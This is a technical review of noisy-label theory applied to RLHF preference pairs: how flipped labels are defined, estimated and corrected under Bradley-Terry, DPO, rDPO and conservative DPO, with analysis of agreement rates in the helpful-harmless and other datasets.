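# Detecting Flipped Labels in Pairwise Preference Data: What Noisy-Label Theory Guarantees

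## What a preference label is and how it can be wrong

To create preference data, a person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the response they like better. The prompt, the two responses and the pick make up a preference pair, and the pick is the pair's label. Developers train language models on large collections of these pairs so that the models write more of what people prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

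Some preference labels mark the wrong response as better. Statisticians have long studied how to learn from mislabelled data, often in tasks such as sorting pictures into categories, and in the last few years researchers have applied their methods to preference pairs. The methods do not transfer automatically, because an error in a preference label is harder to define. There is no outside fact to check the label against, as there is when a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat".

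Some wrong labels are easy to spot. In one conversation from Anthropic's widely used public helpful-harmless dataset, a user who has been asking about dates agrees that board games are a great idea and asks if there are any others. In one response, the assistant says it is an expert on board games and offers to invent a custom game for the couple. The other response suggests dancing, the beach, a hike, cooking together or taking a class. The label favours the response about board games. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, reviewed part of the dataset by hand and counted this pair as a plain mistake. The user may have meant other board games or other activities, but the preferred response doesn't suggest any of either.

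### The Bradley-Terry model, reward models and DPO

To say how often labels go wrong, the theory first needs a model of how they arise when nothing goes wrong. Nearly all the work on language models uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, sets it out as follows. Each item has a hidden strength p, and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Write each strength as e^r, where r is the item's reward, and the formula becomes

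P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The probability of choosing A over B depends only on the margin, d = r_A − r_B, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. At a margin of zero, the two responses are equally likely to be chosen. As the margin moves away from zero, the better response becomes more likely to be chosen, but never certain. A pair with a true margin near zero is a hard pair, and careful annotators split on it.

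Nobody observes the rewards, so developers train a reward model to estimate them, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. For each pair, training lowers the loss −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), where "winner" means the response that the label favours. The loss is close to zero when the winner scores far above the loser, and it grows as the margin, r_winner − r_loser, falls. A negative margin means that the reward model ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label. In standard RLHF, developers then train another language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from its original version.

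Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a known solution to the penalised problem: the best possible language model takes the starting model π_ref, multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets how heavily departures from the starting model count. Solved for the reward, this gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so that term cancels, leaving an implicit margin

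d = β [log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B))].

The DPO loss is −log σ of the implicit margin of the labelled winner over the other response. If β is 0.1 and training has raised one response's log-probability by 6 and lowered the other's by 4, the implicit margin is 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1 in favour of the first.

This margin also affects how strongly a pair influences the model's training. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's update is weighted by σ(−d), which is large when the model ranks the pair against its label. The weight is 0.95 at a margin of −3 and 0.05 at +3. So if a model has learned to rank an easy pair correctly by a margin of 3, a wrong label gives that pair about twenty times the weight that a correct label would.

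### Slips, chance and disagreement

A label can favor the worse response because the annotator slipped, because the pair was hard to judge and the choice came down to chance, or because people want different things. In noisy-label theory, a flip is a label opposite to the one the annotator would have given without a slip, so only the first case counts.

Slips, such as misreading a response or clicking the wrong button, can happen on even the easiest pairs. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes an early system that learned from people's choices between short video clips, accounted for slips in its reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. Its stated reason was that people's error rate does not fall to zero even when the difference in reward is extreme. A random answer matches the rater's actual preference half the time, so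 the assumption amounts to a flip rate of 5%.

Chance, by contrast, affects labels less as the margin widens. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, especially between similar texts. When two of the researchers chose the best of four candidates, they agreed about 60% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Some of the disagreement could reflect differences in taste, which asking the same person twice rules out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants judge identical pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden, and they preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If all those pairs were equally hard, and leaving ties aside, people who pick their usual favourite 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8²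 + 0.2² = 0.68). An 80% rate corresponds to a margin of about 1.4. The sample is tiny and the task, judging answers that drew on a user's stored history, was unusual, but the inconsistency is not small.

Machine-made labels can also be inconsistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same responses repeatedly on 29 questions, and each changed its verdict about 14% of the time on average. The rate varied widely between questions. The median was only 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but at worst the verdicts were nearly random. The paper calls this a flip rate, but it measures inconsistency, not mislabelling.

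Annotators can also disagree when each has a firm preference and records it correctly. In the helpful-harmless data, for example, one response to a request for more things to do in San Diego suggests Legoland and the zoo, while the other suggests shopping and craft beer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced disagreements in two datasets to causes of this kind, including personal taste, the format of the answer, and whether and how the model should refuse a request.

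Among pairs with low agreement between annotators, Yeh and colleagues attribute 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions and 2% to plain mistakes. The 2% is not a flip rate, because these pairs were chosen for disagreement. Fresh annotators tend to agree with each other about a plain mistake, and against the recorded label, so such a sample leaves out most plain mistakes, and disagreement between annotators is a poor guide to where they are.

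The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish chance from disagreement. A preference probability of 73% could describe one person who chooses A 73% of the time, or a population in which 73% always choose A and 27% always choose B. One label per pair is not enough to distinguish these cases. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) assumes the second and treats each label as a random draw from the crowd. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind, for instance by representing groups of annotators separately.

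*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that the annotator had no preference to report. It draws on sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions they hold no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever is salient. The paper argues that this is mostly not a problem when responses differ clearly in quality, and that it is worst for questions about values. The helpful-harmless data contain a pair in which both responses advise a user on burgling a neighbour's house. The annotator had to pick one because there was no "both are bad" option. That label carries almost no information about harmlessness, but it is hard to call it flipped, because the annotator had no intended answer for it to reverse.

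### How much contradiction chance produces by itself

Under the Bradley-Terry model, when a pair has a true margin of 1, the label favors the worse response 27% of the time, even if the annotator makes no slips. How common such margins are depends on the data.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report a simulation from September 2026 that compared noisy and noiseless labels. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, sampled 600 responses to each from a small language model, and grouped the responses into 300,000 pairs. A reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the true reward. They labeled each pair twice, once without noise by picking the response with the higher reward, and once with noise by drawing the winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. The two sets of labels differed on 33.6% of the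 pairs, although no label in either set was flipped.

That share is what one would get if every pair had a margin of about 0.7. It is not an estimate for human annotators, because it depends on the numerical scale of that reward model and because both responses always came from the same source, which tends to make them similar. Real datasets often share the second feature, though. The randomness in the labels did little harm. Reward models trained on the noisy labels followed the same trend with growing data as those trained on clean ones, with a slightly looser fit (for the smallest model, an R² of 0.951 against 0.992). This is expected with a Bradley-Terry loss, which accounts for the worse response winning 27% of the time at a margin of 1 but does not account for flips.

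When both are present, the proportion of each depends heavily on the margin. The table applies the Bradley-Terry formula to a dataset in which 10% of labels are flipped at random.

| True margin | Labels opposing the better response, no flips | The same, with 10% flips | Share of those opposing labels that are flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 40% | 15% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% | 23% |
| 2 | 12% | 20% | 45% |
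| 3 | 5% | 14% | 69% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 11% | 94% |

### The noise transition matrix

The theory treats a label as the outcome of two steps: drawing a choice from the Bradley-Terry model, then reversing it with probability ε. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from simulated annotators, implemented these steps as a program. It also tested them separately, with one simulated annotator who draws choices from the model but never reverses them, and another who always prefers the better clip but reverses 10% of the answers. The learning algorithms often did badly with either annotator.

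A noise transition matrix describes the second step. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) defines it for any number of categories. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that a true label i is observed as label j, so every row sums to one. A preference label has two possible values, so its matrix is two by two.

| | Recorded: A preferred | Recorded: B preferred |
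|---|---|---|
| Intended: A preferred | 1 − ε | ε |
| Intended: B preferred | ε | 1 − ε |

The two rows of the matrix can have different error rates, and *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) writes it that way for a two-class cancer dataset. For pairs, a single ε is usually enough. Which response is called A is arbitrary, and swapping the two reverses the label. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* to show that two unequal rates have the same effect on reward modelling as one averaged rate. The matrix also makes a stronger, unstated assumption that ε is the same for every pair. This assumption fails when flips depend on the prompt and the responses, which the literature calls instance-dependent noise.

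Putting the steps together gives the probability q that the record shows A as the winner. Either the annotator chose A and the label survived, or the annotator chose B and the label flipped:

q = (1 − ε) σ(d) + ε (1 − σ(d)) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(d).

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) starts from this formula. q stays between ε and 1 − ε, however wide the margin. The theory also needs ε to be below one half, because a flip rate of ε with rewards r produces exactly the same data as a flip rate of 1 − ε with rewards −r. Ziegler and colleagues accidentally trained a model on something like these reversed rewards when a bug flipped the sign of both their reward and their penalty for drifting from the original model. Training ran overnight, and by morning the model wrote only the sexually explicit text that labelers had instructions to rate lowest.

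Much confusion comes from what "true label" means in the matrix. In the two-step account, it is the answer the annotator meant to give, including any chance variation in that answer. If it instead means the better response, the matrix has to account for that variation too. The error probability is then 1 − q for a pair whose better response is A, and it differs from pair to pair. In the September 2026 simulation, a third of the labels are noise under this second definition, but none are under the two-step account.

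### Training well, estimating the flip rate, finding the flips

A method for noisy preferences can aim at three things, and success at one does not bring the others.

A method can aim to train a good model despite the flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that a corrected DPO loss does this under certain conditions, but they assume that the flip rate ε is known, and in practice they tune it by cross-validation. Their correction treats all pairs alike and does not identify which labels are wrong. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) observe that most existing theory likewise gives guarantees about the trained model or the optimisation, not about which labels are flipped.

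Estimating the flip rate ε is a separate problem, because q depends on both ε and the margin. If A wins 68.5% of the time, the margin may be 1 with a flip rate of 10%, or 0.78 with no flips. The share of labels that favor the worse response approaches ε only when the margin is so wide that the worse response almost never wins by chance. Estimating ε from such pairs requires knowing independently which pairs they are.

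Finding individual flips is harder still, even with ε and every margin known exactly. Among 100,000 pairs, each with a margin of 1 and a 10% chance of a flip, about 10,000 labels are flipped. Flagging every label that opposes the better response catches about 7,300 of them, a detection rate of 73%. The rule misses the other 2,700 because their original labels favored the worse response by chance, and the flip made them favor the better one. It also flags about 24,200 unflipped labels, a false-flag rate of 27%, so only 23% of the flagged labels are actually flips (the precision). Restricting the flags to pairs with a margin of 5 would raise the precision to 94% but leave every flip on closer pairs undetected.

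## How many labels in Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset are flipped

Nobody has directly measured the flip rate of the helpful-harmless dataset. The simplest way would be to give annotators some of their own pairs a second time, but Ghafouri and colleagues note that widely used preference datasets rarely include repeats. Outside analysts usually get the prompts, the responses and one label per pair, and according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they may not know who gave each label. Instead of a measured flip rate, they have agreement rates, which researchers sometimes quote as if they were error rates.

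*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they picked the better response. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so a worker who forgot which task they were doing would have reversed the label.

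The researchers discarded every comparison on which the worker gave the weakest available preference, which should have removed some hard pairs. They screened workers by spot-checking their writing, not by the quality of their labels, because they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well.

### From 63% agreement to an error rate

Bai and colleagues later compared Anthropic researchers' labels with crowdworkers' labels on about 320 pairs and found that they agreed about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 58% to 68%. Bai and colleagues also suspected the sample was a bad one, because their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

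Some of the disagreement may come from differences in fact-checking rather than from labeling errors. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and workers often preferred responses with links that did not work. A researcher who tried such a link would have disagreed with a label that the worker recorded as intended.

To turn 63% into an error rate, suppose that every pair has one right answer, and that the researcher and the worker each get it wrong independently with probability e. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

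agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e).

Setting this to 0.63 gives e = 24.5%, with a range of 20% to 30% from sampling error. The conclusion that about a quarter of the labels are flipped depends entirely on the supposition. If a share p of choices on a pair go to response A, two independent choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the agreement rate is the average of this over all pairs. Very different datasets can have the same average, and each row below gives 63%.

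| Situation | Flipped crowdworker labels |
|---|---|
| Every pair is clear, researchers never slip, and workers slip 37% of the time | 37% |
| Every pair is clear, and both groups slip 24.5% of the time | 24.5% |
| 68% of pairs are coin tosses, and both groups slip 5% of the time | 5% |
| 74% of pairs are coin tosses, and everyone agrees on the rest | 0% |
| Every pair has a true margin of 1.13, and nobody slips | 0% |

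The agreement rate sets an upper limit on the flip rate. If workers mislabel fewer than half the pairs, and their errors are independent of the researchers' choices, then a flip rate of ε causes disagreement on at least a share ε of the pairs. So 63% agreement rules out a flip rate above 37%, at least for pairs like those 320, but it doesn't rule out any lower rate.

Bai and colleagues' largest reward model, trained on the workers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. This suggests that coin tosses don't explain all of the disagreement between workers and researchers. A model can outperform its annotators when their errors are independent, because the errors average out over many labels, but it can't gain this way on pairs where the label is a coin toss. The evidence is weak because both the difference and the sample were small.

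The 63% figure is not a fixed property of the pairs either. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students relabel 720 pairs from the dataset, with two students per pair and "no preference" as an option. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs and picked opposite responses on 19%. About 20% of all answers were "no preference". These figures imply that both students picked a side on about 69% of the pairs and agreed on about 72% of those.

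The students also rated each response separately, from 1 to 5. The preference implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, though most of the mismatches involved a tie. The pairs on which two students strongly disagreed also changed with the format, with an overlap of only about a quarter. So a pair that looks hard in one annotation exercise may not look hard in another, which makes it harder to separate hard pairs from mislabelled ones by collecting a few more opinions.

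### Ten reward models trained on the same labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for bad labels without collecting more human judgments. They trained ten reward models on the helpful-harmless data, shuffling the order each time, and averaged the ten margins for each pair. About 25% of the pairs had a negative average margin, even though the models had trained on those labels.

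The average margins often make sense. In one pair, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running they are interested in, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. The average margin for this pair is 0.0027. It is 9.16 in favour of the refusal for a pair in which one response refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other provides one.

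Wang and colleagues then sorted the training data by average margin, split it into tenths and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on a validation set. Those trained on the next two tenths scored about 50%, and the remaining data produced useful models. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made those pairs useful for training. Wang and colleagues took these results as further confirmation that the dataset contains noise, mainly from inconsistent annotation.

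The experiment shows that the lowest fifth of labels by margin mostly favours the worse response. This does not confirm that the labels are flipped, because the annotators may not have slipped but made honest choices that happened to go against the odds. Even with no slips and a true margin of 1.1 on every pair, chance would make 25% of the labels favour the worse response. A good reward model would give those labels negative margins, so sorting by margin would gather them at the bottom. A model trained only on them would learn the preferences backwards, and reversing them would fix that.

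Wang and colleagues checked the ranking by having GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of a group near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The ranking is therefore informative, and very negative margins suggest flipped labels. One pair that they list as incorrect, about how to study for a test, has an average margin of −5.86. If the true margin is that wide, chance would produce such a label about once in 350 pairs. But a margin just below zero is almost no evidence of a labeling mistake, and it counts the same toward the 25% figure as a very negative one.

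### Eight outside reward models and 160 pairs read by hand

Reward models trained on a dataset can absorb its mistakes. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) instead used eight existing reward models from the top of RewardBench, a public leaderboard, and counted how many agreed with each label.

| Models that agree with the label | Helpful | Harmless | All |
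|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

The first two rows add up to the "over 25%" in the paper's abstract. Most of that quarter consists of pairs on which the models also disagree with each other, as one would expect of hard pairs. The excess in the harmless data arises because often both responses are bad, and neither the models nor the original annotators could mark them both as bad.

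The 7% of labels that all eight models contradict are more suspicious. If each model independently disagreed with a correct label 30% of the time, all eight would do so for about one label in 15,000. Nearly all of the 7% must therefore have a shared cause, which could be a flipped label, an honest choice of the worse response, or a taste that the models share but the annotator did not. In one such pair, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The label favours a response that suggests talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs over one that recommends a dog bed and toys. The label is probably a mistake, but the annotator could have found that response funny and chosen it on purpose.

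To find the reasons for the counts, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each row of the table and had three annotators judge every pair and explain their choices. This is the hand review in which plain mistakes accounted for only 2% of the pairs with low agreement between annotators. Among the pairs where no model agreed with the label and most of the annotators also opposed it, the researchers attributed 64% to plain mistakes. The rest involved matters of taste, different standards, or two bad responses.

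The published percentages are consistent with 21 mistakes among 33 cases. That would make 21 of the 40 sampled pairs mistakes, or about 3.7% of the whole dataset when scaled up (2.6% to 4.8% allowing for sampling error). This is the closest figure to a count of actual flips, but it excludes any that at least one model missed. The table in Yeh and colleagues' paper shows what share of the examined cases in the no-agreement group were mistakes, and gives no total for the other 93% of the data. It therefore doesn't support their statement that 64% of human mistakes occur in that group, which would put the total near 6%.

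Yeh and colleagues trained a DPO model on the original data, and it predicted 72% of the test labels. By the same argument, at most 28% of those labels can be random flips, which lowers the ceiling from 37%. The flip rate could only reach 28% if every other label matched the model's ranking, which leaves no room for hard pairs. If a fifth of the pairs are so close that either label is equally likely, in line with the share of "no preference" answers that Dsouza and Kovatchev collected, the ceiling falls to 22.5%. Flip rates of 5% and 20% are both consistent with all of this evidence.

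Yeh and colleagues then cleaned the data by reversing the labels that no model agreed with and removing the harmless pairs with low agreement. GPT-4o rated the model trained on the cleaned data as better than or equal to one trained on the original data on 77 of 100 prompts. Test accuracy also rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on its own version of the data, and removing contested pairs makes a test easier.

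### Agreement in other datasets

OpenAI's early datasets have higher agreement than Anthropic's 63%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced its training data. A separate group who had not passed the first group's screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers and researchers agreed on 73% of summary comparisons.

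Agreement rates in newer datasets span a similar range. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) gave its annotators scoring rubrics for legal answers and reached about 80% agreement in a double-blind check of 5% of its 1,331 pairs. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) reports 83.8% agreement on pairs of images, excluding pairs that either annotator called a tie.

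The last column applies the formula for independent, equal errors, mainly to show how much it would claim.

| Labels compared | Agreement | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-harmless, researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | 24.5% |
| Helpful-harmless, students who both picked a side | 72% | 17% |
| InstructGPT, training labelers | 72.6% | 16% |
| InstructGPT, separate group | 77.3% | 13% |
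| Summaries, labelers and researchers | 73% | 16% |
| Research reports, experts | 71.4% | 17% |
| Legal answers, double-blind check | about 80% | 11% |
| Images, ties left out | 83.8% | 9% |

The figures in that column depend on how ties are treated and how strong the preferences are, so they are not a reliable way to rank these datasets by quality. In the image study, annotators agree 83.8% of the time when ties are excluded, but their kappa is only 0.49 when a tie counts as a third answer. (Kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.) In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

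Unlike most datasets, the summarization data can be used to test whether labelers' disagreement with researchers comes mainly from coin tosses. On one subset, single labelers agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If all the disagreement came from coin tosses, voting would leave the figure at 72%. If it came from independent errors at an equal rate on every pair, voting would raise it to 78%. The observed 77% is close to the second prediction, so coin tosses cannot be the main explanation for that subset. This doesn't show that the errors were slips, because data in which every pair had a margin of 1.6 and nobody slipped would also give 78%.

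The researchers on that project agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. People can catch oversights through discussion, but they can also be persuaded to give up a real preference.

A model can also match people's labels more often than people agree with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats its 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on its labels. That bound holds if experts disagree only on pairs where each of them chooses at random. But if each expert errs independently 17% of the time, a model that always picked the better report would match 83% of their individual labels.

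### Where "20 to 40% noisy" comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often open by stating that 20 to 40% of preference labels are wrong. A common source for this figure is *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), whose abstract describes 20 to 40% of training pairs as noisy. The paper supports this with a table of ten entries from earlier work, but only one of the ten is about human annotators. That entry gives a noise rate of 19 to 37% for crowdworkers on MT-Bench, a set of test questions, which is equivalent to 63 to 81% agreement.

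The other nine entries measure how often a label from an AI judge or a reward model differs from a reference label. On the helpful-harmless data, an AI judge's labels differ from the reference labels about 28 to 30% of the time. This rate combines the judge's mistakes, the annotators' mistakes and honest disagreement. It is reasonable to call it noise when the AI's own labels will be used as training data, one of the cases Gao and colleagues have in mind, but it is weak evidence of how often the annotators made mistakes.

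They also define noise more broadly than flips, counting a label as noisy if it contradicts a trusted reward model's ranking. One of their simulated annotators draws choices from a Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable temperature. At a temperature of 1, which is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, their settings imply a noise rate of just under 30% for dialogue and a little over 20% for summaries. Chance alone can therefore account for the lower half of the "20 to 40%" range, without any slips. This doesn't prove that it does in real data, because the reward model was trained on real labels, and any flips among them would have shrunk its margins and so raised the simulated noise rate.

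Wang and colleagues make a similar unsupported inference when they cite the 63% from Anthropic and the 72.6% from InstructGPT as examples of "incorrect and ambiguous preferences". Others who repeat the claim tend to drop the word "ambiguous".

### What changes when inconsistent raters are dropped

Ghafouri and colleagues found that leaving out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in the PluriHarms dataset. This figure also isn't a flip rate, because the dataset contains no preference pairs. Annotators rated each prompt's harmfulness from 0 to 100, and a prompt counted as harmful if most of its raters put it above 50.

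To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped prompts by type of harm and compared the variance of each person's ratings within a group with the variance over random sets of prompts. They then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt, from everyone or only from the more consistent half, and compared the majority verdicts. In the appendix, using only the consistent half changes the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the inconsistent half changes it on 11, so part of the effect comes simply from changing who votes. Someone who draws sharp distinctions between milder and worse prompts of the same type will also score as inconsistent, so the measure doesn't isolate carelessness.

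The more useful result for preference data is that the more consistent half of raters rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. If harmlessness labels have a similar bias, their errors will not behave like random flips at a single rate ε, and collecting more labels will not average them out.

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at 44 cases in a second dataset, PRISM, where the same person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave a routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that in 25 of the cases the person had no real preference, and that in 14 the person made up a preference on the spot. Only four looked like confusion about the task, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a response that repeated the prompt. The cases are few and the researchers had to infer what people were thinking,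 but the results suggest that slips are a minor cause of even large inconsistencies in a person's scores.

### Labels that contradict the reward more often than not

A disagreement rate can also be high because people are judging something other than what their labels are checked against. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses human preferences between short clips of a simulated robot hand handling a pen, one of the Adroit tasks. The researchers found that the labels contradicted the task's built-in reward for 60% of the pairs in one dataset and 55% in another, and they describe the annotations as exceptionally noisy.

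An annotator who tries to follow the reward but makes random errors will disagree with it at most half the time on average. Unless the samples are so small that the 55% and 60% rates are due to chance, the annotators must have used a criterion that partly conflicts with the reward. For instance, they may have judged how the movement looked, while the reward adds up a score at every step. Treating 60% as a flip rate would imply that reversing every label improves the data.

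The training results do not look like the effect of random flips either. When Yang and colleagues flipped close to half the labels at random for a simulated four-legged robot, the preference-based methods performed worse. Yet their own method, trained on the human labels for the pen, scored 70 and 89 on the two datasets by the task's reward, while a rival called LiRE scored 4.5 and 14.4. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method also learns from recordings of the hand at work, and the pen version has an added component that imitates them, so it might have done well even with poor labels.

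## Robust DPO: correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Developers who know the flip rate can correct for flipped labels without identifying which labels are flipped. They change the training loss so that noisy labels lead, on average, to the model that clean labels would produce. Researchers developed two ways to do this for ordinary classification years before anyone applied them to language models.

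Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues described one of them in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Let z be the margin that the model gives the labelled winner, and let ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) be the usual loss. If the label pointed the other way, the loss would be ℓ(−z). The corrected loss f has to equal the clean loss once the random flips average out, whichever response the annotator meant to choose:

(1 − ε) f(z) + ε f(−z) = ℓ(z)

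(1 − ε) f(−z) + ε f(z) = ℓ(−z)

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes f(−z) and gives

f(z) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

We can confirm this by substituting f back into the first equation. The coefficients of ℓ(−z) are −ε(1 − ε) and +ε(1 − ε), which cancel. The coefficients of ℓ(z) add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, which cancels the denominator. Only ℓ(z) remains, so f is an unbiased estimate of the clean loss. On a synthetic dataset, Natarajan and colleagues' methods kept accuracy above 88% with 40% of the labels corrupted.

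*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* extends this to any number of categories by multiplying the losses by the inverse of the noise transition matrix, and calls it the backward correction. It also describes a forward correction, which changes the model's prediction instead. The model predicts the intended answer with probability σ(z). The formula for q from the two-step account turns that into a prediction about the recorded label, and training compares this prediction with the record:

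−log[ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(z)].

This loss differs in value from the clean loss, but the paper proves that the same model minimizes both if the model is flexible enough. This property is weaker than unbiasedness, yet the forward correction did better in the paper's experiments.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* used the forward correction in 2017, though not under that name. It assumes a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which makes the predicted probability 0.05 + 0.9σ(d), the same as the forward correction with ε = 0.05.

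### rDPO and conservative DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues apply the backward correction to DPO, with z as DPO's implicit margin, and call the result robust DPO (rDPO). The same algebra works for the loss of a separate reward model.

Their main point of comparison is conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023. It has a plus sign where rDPO has a minus, and no denominator:

(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z).

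This loss treats each label as right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it is an upper bound on the forward-corrected loss. However, the two losses reach their lowest values at different points, so minimizing the bound does not minimize the forward-corrected loss.

The logistic loss has the property that ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z. Substituting this into both formulas shows how they differ from ordinary DPO:

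- conservative DPO = ℓ(z) + εz
- rDPO = ℓ(z) − εz / (1 − 2ε)

Conservative DPO adds a term to the DPO loss that penalizes large margins, while rDPO adds one that rewards them. Both terms are linear in the margin z, so both losses stay convex.

### One preference under four losses

Suppose annotators mean to choose A over B 90% of the time, a true margin of 2.20, and 20% of labels are flipped. The labels then favour A 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74% of the time. With unlimited labels for this pair, the four losses settle at these values:

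| Loss | Preference for A that it fits | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 64.4% | 0.59 |
| Forward correction | 90% | 2.20 |
| rDPO | 90% | 2.20 |

DPO fits the recorded share, 74%. Conservative DPO fits 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 64.4%, which adds the noise a second time. The other two undo the noise and fit (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 90%.

All four margins have the right sign. This is true in general, because ε + (1 − 2ε)p is above one half exactly when p is. With enough labels and a flexible enough model, developers who only want to know which response is better don't need a correction.

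The size of the margins matters for DPO, though, because training shifts the log-probability of one response relative to the other by the margin divided by β. A smaller β would make up for the effect of flips if they shrank every margin by the same factor, but they shrink wide margins more. With 20% flips, DPO turns a true margin of 0.5 into 0.30 (59% of its true size) and a true margin of 5 into 1.36 (27%).

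Overestimating ε does more damage than underestimating it. In the example, a developer who assumes 10% flips gets a margin of 1.39 from rDPO, which is closer to the true margin than DPO's 1.05. One who assumes 25% gets 3.89. At 26% or more, rDPO has no finite solution, and the margin grows for as long as training continues. On pairs where every annotator would intend the same answer, the share of opposing labels is ε, so even a slight overestimate leaves rDPO without a finite solution.

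### When each pair has only one label

The example relies on many labels per pair, whereas most preference datasets have one. A large enough model can fit each label separately, in which case the label noise doesn't average out.

In that situation rDPO's loss has no lower bound. At ε = 0.2, a single label contributes 0.69 to the loss at a margin of 0, −1.66 at a margin of 5 and −3.33 at a margin of 10. The model can keep lowering the loss by widening its margins in the direction of the labels, including the flipped ones. DPO's loss can't fall below zero, so widening a margin beyond 5 barely lowers it. Conservative DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 here, and rises after that. This also holds down the margins of pairs that should have a margin of 3, but it stops the model from becoming very confident in a flipped label.

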